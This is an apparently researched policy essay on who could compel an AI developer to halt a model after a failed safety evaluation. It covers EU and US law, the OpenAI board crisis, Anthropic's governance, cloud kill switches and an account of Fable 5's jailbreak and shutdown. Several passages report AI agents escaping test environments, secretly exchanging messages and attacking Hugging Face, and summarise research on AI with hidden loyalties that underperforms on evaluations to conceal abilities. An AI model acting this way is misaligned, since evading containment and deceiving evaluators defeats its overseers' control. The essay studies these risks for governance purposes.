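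This reply is mostly right. A verdict can bind a company without being as exact as a vote count, and AI evaluators will never be able to offer that kind of certainty. But the FDA's judgments bind manufacturers because the law makes the FDA the judge. Manufacturers also need its permission before they can sell most of these devices, so a product stays off the market until any dispute is resolved. Drug companies normally have to name the main outcome of a trial before they see the results, which makes it harder to change the threshold afterwards.

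The FDA's reviewers also have an easier job in one respect, because most of the AI devices they have approved do one narrow task, such as reading a scan, and a qualified outsider can follow the evidence. Rost notes that the agency had not authorized any device built on generative AI, and doubts whether its methods would carry over easily.

Financial auditing is closer to AI evaluation today, because companies choose and pay their auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies showed how this arrangement can fail, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect and discipline auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms, so that a developer cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and the firms that audit them.

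## Who has the legal power to order an AI developer to stop

As president, Trump commanded the executive branch. He could fire federal officials, appoint others and pardon people who had helped him. The head of an AI developer has no such power over the federal officials who regulate the company, so a developer that resisted a lawful order would start from a much weaker position than Trump did.

Someone in government must have the power to order a developer to stop, and must want to use it. In 2020, state and local officials had legal duties and deadlines for certifying the election, and they did not work for Trump. A federal AI regulator would work for the president. Even under a strong law, whether a developer is ordered to stop might depend more on its relationship with the White House than on the safety of its models.

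### What Europe can order

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the strongest power now in force. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the broadly capable kind used in chatbots. An amendment in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these powers.

Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if the company's documents do not settle whether the company follows the rules, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. So, unlike METR at Anthropic, these evaluators do not depend on the company's goodwill.

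Article 93 then lets the Commission tell the company to follow the rules, to reduce a risk, or to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can tell the company to reduce a risk only if the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern". This standard is fairly low, because a concern can be well founded long before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous.

The Act calls these instructions "requests", but a company that ignores one risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. A developer with a decisive lead might still expect to gain more than that by continuing.

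A failed evaluation has no automatic effect under the Act. The model stays on the market until the Commission acts, and the Commission may hold talks with the company first. Once the Commission decides, the company gains little time by suing, because a lawsuit in the EU's courts does not suspend the decision unless a judge orders a suspension.

The larger weakness is that these powers concern the European market. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, so it gives the Commission no clear way to halt a training run. An American developer could also leave Europe and keep running the model elsewhere.

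### California, New York and the voluntary federal tests

American states have mostly required developers to publish their safety plans. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and bills in several other states take this approach, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around it.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025).

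A developer must follow its own framework, so if it has promised there to withhold any model that crosses a certain threshold, releasing such a model breaks the law. But the developer can rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A million-dollar penalty is also trivial for a company with billions in revenue. An outside evaluator's adverse finding has no legal effect of its own.

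California nearly enacted a much stronger law, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, required safeguards checked by outside auditors, and created a state agency to oversee the most advanced models, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

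The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version dropped the ban and closely followed California's law. Like that law, it sets no automatic consequence for a model failing an evaluation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

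Trump signed an executive order around the beginning of June 2026 that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The administration has not published the framework for these tests, so outsiders do not know what counts as failing or what officials plan to do about a model that fails. Because the reviews are voluntary, a company has no legal duty to act on the result.

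In practice the reviews may be less voluntary than that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. Developers also know that officials can apply pressure in other ways, because the government used export controls to force the suspension of Fable 5. In early December, the White House's task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

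The government may be able to stop a model, but it has not committed to a standard for doing so. A developer cannot prove that it passed a test whose pass mark is secret, and the public cannot tell whether officials allowed a model because it was safe or because the company had political connections.

### Congress moves from audits to approval

At the start of 2026, Congress was far from giving anyone the power to stop an AI developer. A bipartisan House draft bill released in June relied on private audits after training, and IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out that no federal agency could have blocked a release under the bill. The bill would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

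The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, went further. It would have let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that these orders could also cover models a company used only internally. This would have closed the gap left by orders that cover only customers.

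Developers would also have had to pay for an independent audit every year. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that the audit report would have gone to the new federal regulator, the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who opted in, with a redacted version for the public. The right officials would have learned of a bad audit, but one of them would still have had to decide to act.

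Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported the same day on a separate bill that would have let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

The demands grew after AI agents escaped from test environments over the summer. On 16 September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate that government, rather than AI companies, should set binding standards. By 4 December there were three serious proposals. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

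Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of this version. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards.

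SAFE is the only one of the three that would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve, and the only one with bipartisan support. Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, by which time developers could have released several generations of models.

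None of these proposals is law. Those already introduced will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Any bill will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

The first of Anthropic's two very different contributions to this debate was a draft bill that it circulated privately and Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that, to block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous, whatever an independent evaluator had found. The court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

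The second came in November, in Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei proposed that the government be able to block risky training, and that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The essay outlines legislation but leaves much of the legal detail open.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who bears the burden of proof | Default while a dispute runs | Court review |
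|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Commerce Department | Government, which has to identify the danger | Model runs until officials block it, then stops | After the order |
| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator | Developer, which needs approval | Model stays unreleased | After a refusal |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary, with government evaluators | Shared: the developer has to meet standards, the secretary has to justify a block | Model can go ahead until the secretary blocks it | After the order |
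| Anthropic's leaked draft | Federal court | Government | Model keeps running until the court rules | Before any order |
| Amodei's November plan | Government | Shared: companies assess risks, the government has to act to block training | A fixed wait for much stronger models; other work continues until blocked | Left open |

The table entries marked "after" follow the general rule of US administrative law. A company can sue to overturn an agency's decision, but the decision normally stays in effect unless a judge suspends it. The company usually has to show that the agency acted unlawfully or unreasonably, which is harder than showing that the agency may have been wrong. So even under the revised FRONTIER Act or SAFE, the developer would bear much of the burden once the commerce secretary had signed an order.

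### What happens during the argument

Suppose an evaluator reports on 1 March that a new model fails a safety standard, and the developer disputes the finding for six months. If the law requires approval before release, the model stays off the market until September. If the government has to win in court before it can stop the developer, customers use the model until September, and so may anyone who wants to misuse it.

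Requiring approval before release therefore gives the developer a reason to end the dispute quickly. It will hand over data, fix the safeguard or accept a narrower release, because each week of argument costs it sales. A developer whose model is already running has no such incentive, and it may release a successor before the judge rules, so the government could win its case against a model that hardly anyone still uses.

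The rule should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm from running a dangerous model during the dispute, and B the benefit lost by keeping a safe one switched off. On average, keeping the model off is better when

pH > (1 − p)B

or when p is above B/(B + H). If the harm would be 50 times the lost benefit, the model should stay off whenever the chance of danger is above about 2 per cent. If the two are equal, the chance has to be above 50 per cent.

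This supports requiring approval for models that might help someone make a biological weapon, but not for an ordinary update to a customer-service chatbot. It also shows why developers and safety advocates can agree on the evidence and still want different rules. A company may count lost medical research and a lead lost to a less careful rival as part of B, and these could be large. Regulators may increase B further by moving slowly, because the public tends to blame them more for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one.

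Anthropic's leaked draft would have required the government to show an imminent catastrophic risk before ordering a developer to stop. That is a very high standard, largely because the risk would have to be imminent. METR's finding that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold could not have supported an order under the draft, because METR still considered the risk of catastrophe low.

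Lawyers could also argue for years over what "catastrophic" means. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not settled which incidents were serious enough to report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the California and New York laws require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident, but the House draft of June 2026 did not. A model that caused many smaller disasters might therefore count as catastrophic under the House draft but not under the state laws.

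Hashim reports further objections to the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public, but not how the public might suffer without one. This seems slightly unfair, because a judge who had just found an imminent risk of catastrophe would surely consider it. His stronger complaint was that the draft would have stopped state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, which could have made a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. The draft would also have let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

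Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

Requiring approval before release also has weaknesses. One is that developers can be allowed to proceed if the reviewer misses a deadline. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. But CAISI could not have blocked a model, and a developer could have released one if the evaluation was late. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the rule would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. A president who disliked the rule could defeat it by cutting CAISI's budget.

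A law can also require developers to have a model tested without requiring the model to pass. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Testing before release gives officials time to act, but the developer can still release the model by default unless officials must also approve it.

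Finally, a developer that needs permission to release a model may already be using it. If a licensing law covered only releases, the company could have the model write code for its successor during the six months of a dispute. SAFE is stronger here because its evaluators would test a model before internal use, and Amodei's waiting period has a similar aim. His wait would run without anyone having to order it, rather like a president's fixed term. After 90 days, however, the developer could take the next step unless officials blocked it, even if they had not finished their work.

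### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A government that can stop a dangerous model can also stop a safe one that belongs to a company it dislikes. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. Although Anthropic had not failed a safety test, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems.

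The designation limits defense work but does not order anyone to switch off a model. It was still a heavy penalty for a disagreement over contract terms. According to AIChief's *Senate Democrats push to enshrine Anthropic’s AI guardrails on weapons, surveillance*, Schiff told The Verge that trying to kill the company over the dispute was "such a hostile, dictatorial kind of an act".

Anthropic sued over the two designations. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Because the designations rested on different laws, the rulings do not strictly contradict each other. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but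 the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning is a problem for AI safety because a developer needs some control over a model to restrict or withdraw it after a failed evaluation. If the government, as a customer, treats that control as a threat, developers have a reason to hand over models they cannot take back.

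The episode probably explains much of Anthropic's leaked draft. Hashim calls the draft the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more afraid of enforcement against itself than of a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. A company in that position would naturally want the commerce secretary to have to go through a judge to act against it.

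Abuse could be harder to detect under an AI safety law than in election certification, because a regulator has to use judgment, while a county canvasser who refuses to certify is plainly breaking a rule. An official who wanted to punish a developer could interpret an ambiguous test harshly, and a court would struggle to tell whether the official was acting out of malice or honest caution. An official could also use this discretion to go easy on a favored company.

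### Independent regulators, courts and the states

One answer to this objection is that the government already has powers it can abuse. It designated Anthropic without any AI safety law. Without such a law, the government would keep those improvised powers, with few written criteria and no expert evaluator whose finding a judge could compare with the official reasons. A law that named the standard, required published reasons and gave the developer a right to reply might protect companies better than they are protected now, but only if it also limited the government's use of other powers for the same purpose.

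Congress could also give the decision to people whom the president cannot easily fire. It has often created commissions whose members serve fixed terms and come from both parties. All three proposals from December instead put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. Schiff called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic dictatorial, but he has proposed a licensing power that the same administration would control.

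An independent commission would help less than it once would have. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several such bodies while they challenged their dismissals. Congress could still require a finding by career scientists before the secretary acts, or make officials publish any decision to overrule them. Either rule would make interference more politically damaging, and would work even if the president can fire his subordinates.

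Courts are a more dependable check, but they are slow. Anthropic waited months for rulings on the supply-chain designations, and it won one case and lost the other. A small company might not survive a wrongful order for that long, while a developer that kept running a dangerous model for that long could do great harm.

A better compromise than Anthropic's draft would be to let an emergency order take effect at once but expire after a short period unless the government persuaded a judge to extend it. American courts already have a similar rule for temporary restraining orders, which a judge can issue without hearing the other side and which normally last at most 14 days unless the judge extends them. With the same limit, an AI regulator could stop a model as soon as it failed an evaluation, then have two weeks to prepare a case for a court. This would favor safety while the facts were least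 clear. The main risk is that two weeks is very little time to prove anything about a frontier model, as METR's 113 days suggest, so Congress would have to choose a standard of proof that an honest evaluator could meet.

The states could also act as a check, as they did in 2020. A state attorney general who thinks a developer has broken the law can sue without the White House's permission. That protects the public if a president shields a favored company, but it does not protect a developer that a president wants to punish. The June draft, the original FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would all have taken much of this role away from the states. The December proposals would leave it with them, but Congress would have to keep that provision through negotiations with Trump, who told foreign leaders in November that he opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump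 warns against robust regulations* (2026).

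## Who inside and around the company would have to carry out the order

After a government signs a stop order, somebody has to shut down the computers. Trump needed help to stay in office, and officials such as Raffensperger and Rosen refused to give it. A developer that wanted to ignore a stop order would also need help, from its own directors and staff and from the companies that fund it, supply its computers and buy its products.

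| Who | What the developer needs from them | Why they might keep helping |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Support for the chief executive's decision | They may share the executive's view, or have little time to question it |
| Staff | Work on running and repairing the systems | They own shares and may be loyal to the leaders |
| Investors | Money for chips and electricity | A halt lowers the value of their stake |
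| Cloud and chip suppliers | Computers, power and spare parts | The developer is a big customer, and some suppliers own part of it |
| Customers | Revenue | Their own products rely on the model |

Most of the officials who refused Trump had little to gain personally if he stayed in office, but nearly everyone in this table would lose money if the developer stopped. One AI company has already had a dispute in which people in these roles had to take sides.

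### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the directors had a legal duty to put its mission of making AI benefit humanity before investors' profits. Four of the six directors voted for the dismissal: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They had the legal power to do it. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

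The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, heard about the decision only shortly before the public did. Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Within hours Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new research team.

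On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said he regretted it. By late Tuesday, the fifth day, the board had agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and only D'Angelo stayed.

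Nobody had overruled the board or shown that it lacked the power to dismiss Altman. According to the staff letter, directors had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission. That was a defensible reading of their legal duty, but OpenAI's collapse would not have stopped the work, because the same people would have continued it at Microsoft, where OpenAI's board had no authority.

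In January 2021 the Justice Department's leaders threatened to resign together to defend the normal procedure against President Trump. OpenAI's employees later used the same threat to shield Sam Altman from the company's normal procedure. A leader's dependence on other people is therefore a check on him only if those people want him to follow the procedure.

The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Sutskever later estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). But many of the signers had joined because of the mission, and they may have thought that the board was wrecking a good company and couldn't explain why.

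### A poorly explained decision

The best argument against drawing a large lesson from those five days is that the directors handled them badly. They gave the staff no examples of Altman's alleged lack of candor, and people asked to accept losing a popular boss, and perhaps a fortune, will want to know why.

More of the reasons came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner testified that the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", Newsday reported. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati, whose signature had helped bring Altman back, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology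 chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). During the crisis, Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026).

Altman told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board," ABC7 News reported. He also criticized how the directors had removed him, and he was probably right about that. If Murati and Sutskever had told their colleagues in November 2023 what they later told the court, fewer people might have signed the letter.

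The board also had no adverse evaluation to cite. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI found that the decision resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not from worries about product safety. The staff therefore never had to choose between their chief executive and a report that a model was dangerous. Some would surely have acted differently if they had, since many of them took such dangers seriously.

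This makes the case weak evidence about how staff would respond to a failed evaluation. It is much stronger evidence that a board acting alone, without a published finding or a legal order to support it, can lose to its own employees within a week. A government order would have had a major advantage over the board's decision because it could also have named Microsoft.

### OpenAI's safety committee

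OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object when it turned its business into a more conventional company in October 2025. In return, it accepted conditions that give part of the board a stronger position than the directors had in 2023.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has to approve the company's actions in this area. It can demand extra precautions "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.

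The committee has used this power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for a delay to a model and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony in a report that otherwise mostly raises concerns. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign that they have any staff of their own. Apart from Kolter, everyone on the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised that within a year it would appoint a second director who served only the nonprofit, but with about a month left it had not named one. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

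Nobody resisted the committee, but a delay of a few weeks is a small request, so people had little reason to refuse. The committee's authority over a model worth billions is still untested.

The committee's power to halt a release is explicit, but its power to stop a training run is less clear, because the memorandum mentions only oversight of safety "processes and practices" during development. OpenAI also has not published its definition of a safety and security issue. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the leadership can approve or reject them while the committee oversees the decision. If the committee has no investigators of its own, most of what it knows will come from the leadership.

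In the summer of 2026, for example, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. The campaign could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes from test environments.

Two attorneys general can enforce these promises. Kathy Jennings of Delaware said that she would sue if she had to and that her office would check on the company every quarter (Delaware Public Media (2025)). In California, disputes over the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco. The directors had less support in 2023, when no public official was committed to backing them. But the attorneys general can enforce only what OpenAI promised, and OpenAI did not promise to stop if an outside evaluator says a model is unsafe.

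### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Outside shareholders therefore cannot replace the board if it stops a profitable model, which removes one of the pressures OpenAI's directors faced.

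The trust's board majority has been less secure in practice than on paper. One of the trust's four board seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in late October. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) points out that this left the board evenly split between the trust's directors and the others, and that the company's rules at the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for several months before the share sale, the trust could have lost a vote on stopping a model because it had not filled a seat.

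A board committee can also check the trust itself. If the trust wants to appoint one particular director of its four, or remove that director without alleging misconduct, the committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, describes the rule. It affects only one seat, but it gives a formal vote to employees, the group that defeated the board at OpenAI.

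The trust's main power is to choose directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that it can also stop some company decisions. loops found that the trust must be told in advance about certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and presumed that it would then act through its directors. To halt a model that the chief executive wanted to keep running, those directors would have to order him to stop it and be ready to dismiss him if he refused. They would then be in the same position as OpenAI's board on that Friday, although with outside evaluators already working in the building they might have a much better explanation.

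Anthropic's directors have a looser legal duty than OpenAI's. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so they must balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose. They may put safety first, but the duty doesn't require it. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how the directors balance the two, and most people buy shares to make money.

### A switch that works in 35 seconds

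For its own research, OpenAI has largely removed one excuse a company could once have given for not fully carrying out a stop order, that it did not know where all its models were running. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers, including jobs for training and testing. The system can halt the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and if the system itself breaks down, the models stop too.

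That last feature resembles the end of a president's term, since the models stop unless something keeps them running. But it applies only during a technical breakdown. Normally, the models run until a person or a monitoring system intervenes, and OpenAI's leaders control both.

A faster off switch would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the people in charge had time to stop testing and judged that they did not need to. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of their tests on 27 June and advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

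### What cloud providers could switch off

If nobody inside the company will act, a government could turn to the cloud providers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that rent developers much of their computing power. A provider can suspend an account, cut the machines off from the network or turn off their power. This would stop a large training run, which needs tens of thousands of chips working together, and the developer could not quickly find that many elsewhere. Serving millions of customers also takes a great deal of hardware, so a provider could end most public use of a model within hours.

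Chipmakers have less immediate power. They can refuse to sell new chips and stop servicing old ones, but the chips a developer already has will keep working for years.

A provider would be reluctant to act without a legal order, since it would be breaking a contract with one of its largest customers, which it may also partly own. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to pay for the equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Google bought about $10 billion. A company in Broadcom's position that cut off Anthropic would lose a customer, endanger a loan and reduce the value of its Anthropic shares. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so an investor's threat to withhold the next payment would not put pressure on it for some time.

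If the order were clear, though, these firms would probably comply, because each has a much larger business to protect than its stake in one developer.

Copied files are a harder problem. A trained model is a set of files, and one with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about a terabyte when each parameter is stored in one byte. Copying it over a connection of ten gigabits per second takes less than 15 minutes. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has enough memory to hold it. That server could not replace a public service, but a small team could use it to keep running the model in private.

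A cloud provider that closes a developer's account has no control over copies of a model on the developer's own machines, on a rival cloud or abroad, and may not know they exist. It also can't control copies that customers run on their own systems, as US Central Command's continued use of Claude showed. Cloud providers can therefore do a lot to enforce an order against training and mass use, but little against a developer that moved its files before the order came.

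### If AI systems replace the staff

All of this assumes that a developer needs people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could end that dependence. The paper is mainly about a small group seizing a country, but most of its reasoning also applies to a company defying an order, which is far easier to do.

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to produce, and these people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has limited what leaders can do. This claim is well supported, although at OpenAI the same dependence on others protected the leader.

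The next premise is that AI will be able to do these people's work better than they can. The report estimates that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain, companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock by 2030. Davidson and colleagues stress that this requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Research staff at AI companies may be among the easier people to replace, because they work on computers. Still, Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, so its staff were still doing a good deal of important work.

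Institutions then have to replace their people with AI. Davidson and colleagues expect competition to push companies and armies to do this, and they expect some leaders to welcome subordinates who do not argue, but they concede that it will not happen overnight. A developer with no human engineers would still depend on outsiders for electricity, chips and banking, and those outsiders could refuse to provide them.

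The most contestable premise is that the AI workforce would be loyal to one person. Davidson and colleagues do not expect this by default, since there will be pressure for AI systems to respect laws and ethical norms. But they describe how it could happen openly, if managers argue that extra ethical limits would harm productivity, or secretly, if an executive tells obedient AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. A secretly loyal model might deliberately do badly on an evaluation to hide what it can do.

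Events at OpenAI over the summer suggest that perfectly loyal AI agents would be difficult to build. Roughly 1,200 of the company's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and some broke into the company's own systems. A chief executive who replaced the staff with agents like these would have a workforce that did not reliably obey anyone. That is little comfort, and better training may make agents more obedient.

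AI workers could also strengthen a board, because they own no shares and cannot take jobs at Microsoft. If OpenAI's systems in 2023 had done the work of its 770 employees and obeyed whoever held legal authority, the directors could have dismissed Altman on Friday and still had a functioning company on Monday. Whether AI labor weakens or strengthens the checks on a developer therefore depends heavily on whose instructions the systems follow when the chief executive's orders conflict with the law.

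### AI systems that follow the law

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems in advance to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone break it. Systems that do AI research should also refuse to help people get around security or insert hidden loyalties into AI models. Companies would write these rules into the documents that describe how their models should behave, keep records of how staff use the models, and let outside auditors check for hidden loyalties.

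The idea is attractive when applied to a stop order. Continuing the training run would be illegal once the order took effect, so an AI engineer built this way would stop working on it. The developer would then need human engineers to continue the run, and they could also refuse.

The rule would have no effect after a failed evaluation unless someone issued an order, because in most places an adverse finding has no legal force. According to the proposal, some dangerous acts, such as inserting a secret loyalty, may not even be illegal.

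They are also unsure how an AI system should act when the parties disagree about what the law requires. A developer could tell its systems that the order is invalid and that its lawyers are about to overturn it. Under a rule like the one for certification boards, a system could treat the order as binding until a court suspends it, and let a judge decide whether the order was right. Its duty would then be ministerial, much like a county canvasser's. But unlike a canvasser, who can read the newspaper, an AI system may know only what its operator lets it see, so a developer might hide the order from it.

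The developer also trains the system, so it can train the rule out again. Davidson and colleagues regard senior executives as the most serious threat and want security measures that bind them as well as junior staff. They argue that if a rule barely reduces productivity and has wide support, a leader would find it harder to remove without attracting attention. That seems right for a company with many people and auditors watching, but such a rule offers much less protection against someone with a private copy of the model files, who could retrain the model to ignore the law without asking anyone.

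## What AI companies have done after adverse decisions

On Friday 12 June 2026, US officials asked Anthropic to take its two newest models offline, and the company left them running. A few hours later, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign users or risk criminal penalties, and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. This is the closest known case to a developer having to decide whether to stop after an outside judgment about its model went against it.

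### Fable 5, from launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, describing it as more capable than any model it had previously offered the general public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5, released the same day, was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a few trusted partners for defending their software. Anyone who got around Fable's safeguards might therefore gain hacking skills that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release.

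A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that government officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a weaker version, also from Anthropic's side, in which the company announced the launch date several times and nobody objected.

Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to make a model do something its safeguards should block. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

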